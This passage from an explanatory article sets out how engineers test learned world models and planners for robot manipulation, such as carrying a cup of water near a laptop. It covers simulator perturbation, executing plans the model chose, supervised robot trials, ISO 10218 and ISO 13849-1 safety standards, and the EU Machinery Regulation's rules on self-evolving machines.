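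Next, engineers change the physics. For the cup, they would vary the water level, gripper-pad friction and camera delay, first in a simulator. The WorldFailBench method works well here. Engineers find two neighbouring conditions between which real success drops sharply, confirm the drop with fresh runs, and check whether the model predicts it.

Engineers then need to test the model on the plans that its own planner chooses. In their survey of manipulation, Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them if the policy can exploit its errors. A policy won't necessarily do so. When Jin and colleagues trained policies inside Ctrl-World, success at adjusting a bottle in the real simulator rose from 55% to 71%, compared with 79% for training in that simulator directly. Engineers can find out whether the errors are being exploited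 only by executing the chosen plans. They can do this in a simulator and measure the adversarial rate and the action-state consistency. For models that output only video, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes RoboWM-Bench, which extracts actions from the generated video and executes them.

Another useful check is whether the controller uses the prediction at all. When Jin and colleagues gave one controller the real future images in place of predicted ones, it succeeded in 66% of trials. It succeeded in 32% without any future images and in 33% with the images in shuffled order.

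The last tests are supervised trials on the robot, with a person at the stop button. The first trials could use a little water and a plastic tray in place of the laptop. Engineers should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many spills to accept, and count spills, broken objects and contact with people separately from failed tasks. They should also record each time the safety filter or the supervisor steps in, because a run without accidents doesn't show that the robot is safe alone if someone had to stop it 20 times.

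### Safety rules for robots and machinery

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the tool, the objects and the surroundings. ISO published the current edition in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It calls for a risk assessment and reliable safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits. The new edition also limits force and pressure during contact with people. These contact limits are meant to protect a person's hand behind the laptop, not the laptop itself. The standard doesn't set an accuracy test for learned planners, and it doesn't cover household robots.

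Many robot safety functions are typically required to meet performance level d of the related standard ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure of the control system per million hours. To show this by testing alone, one robot would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the components and the way the circuits check each other. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for how often a neural network wrongly predicts a safe outcome, such as a laptop staying dry.

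In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, the date of application in its corrected text. Manufacturers must assess the risks of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, including changes in behaviour that they can foresee when they sell the machine. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data available for a year.

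The Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. A latent safety filter that protects people and keeps learning after sale would probably fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stops learning before sale. A planner that only proposes movements, while a conventional controller enforces limits on speed, force and workspace, would probably not count as a safety component. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the planner and controller separate, although a controller that checks only those limits won't detect that water is about to spill from a container.
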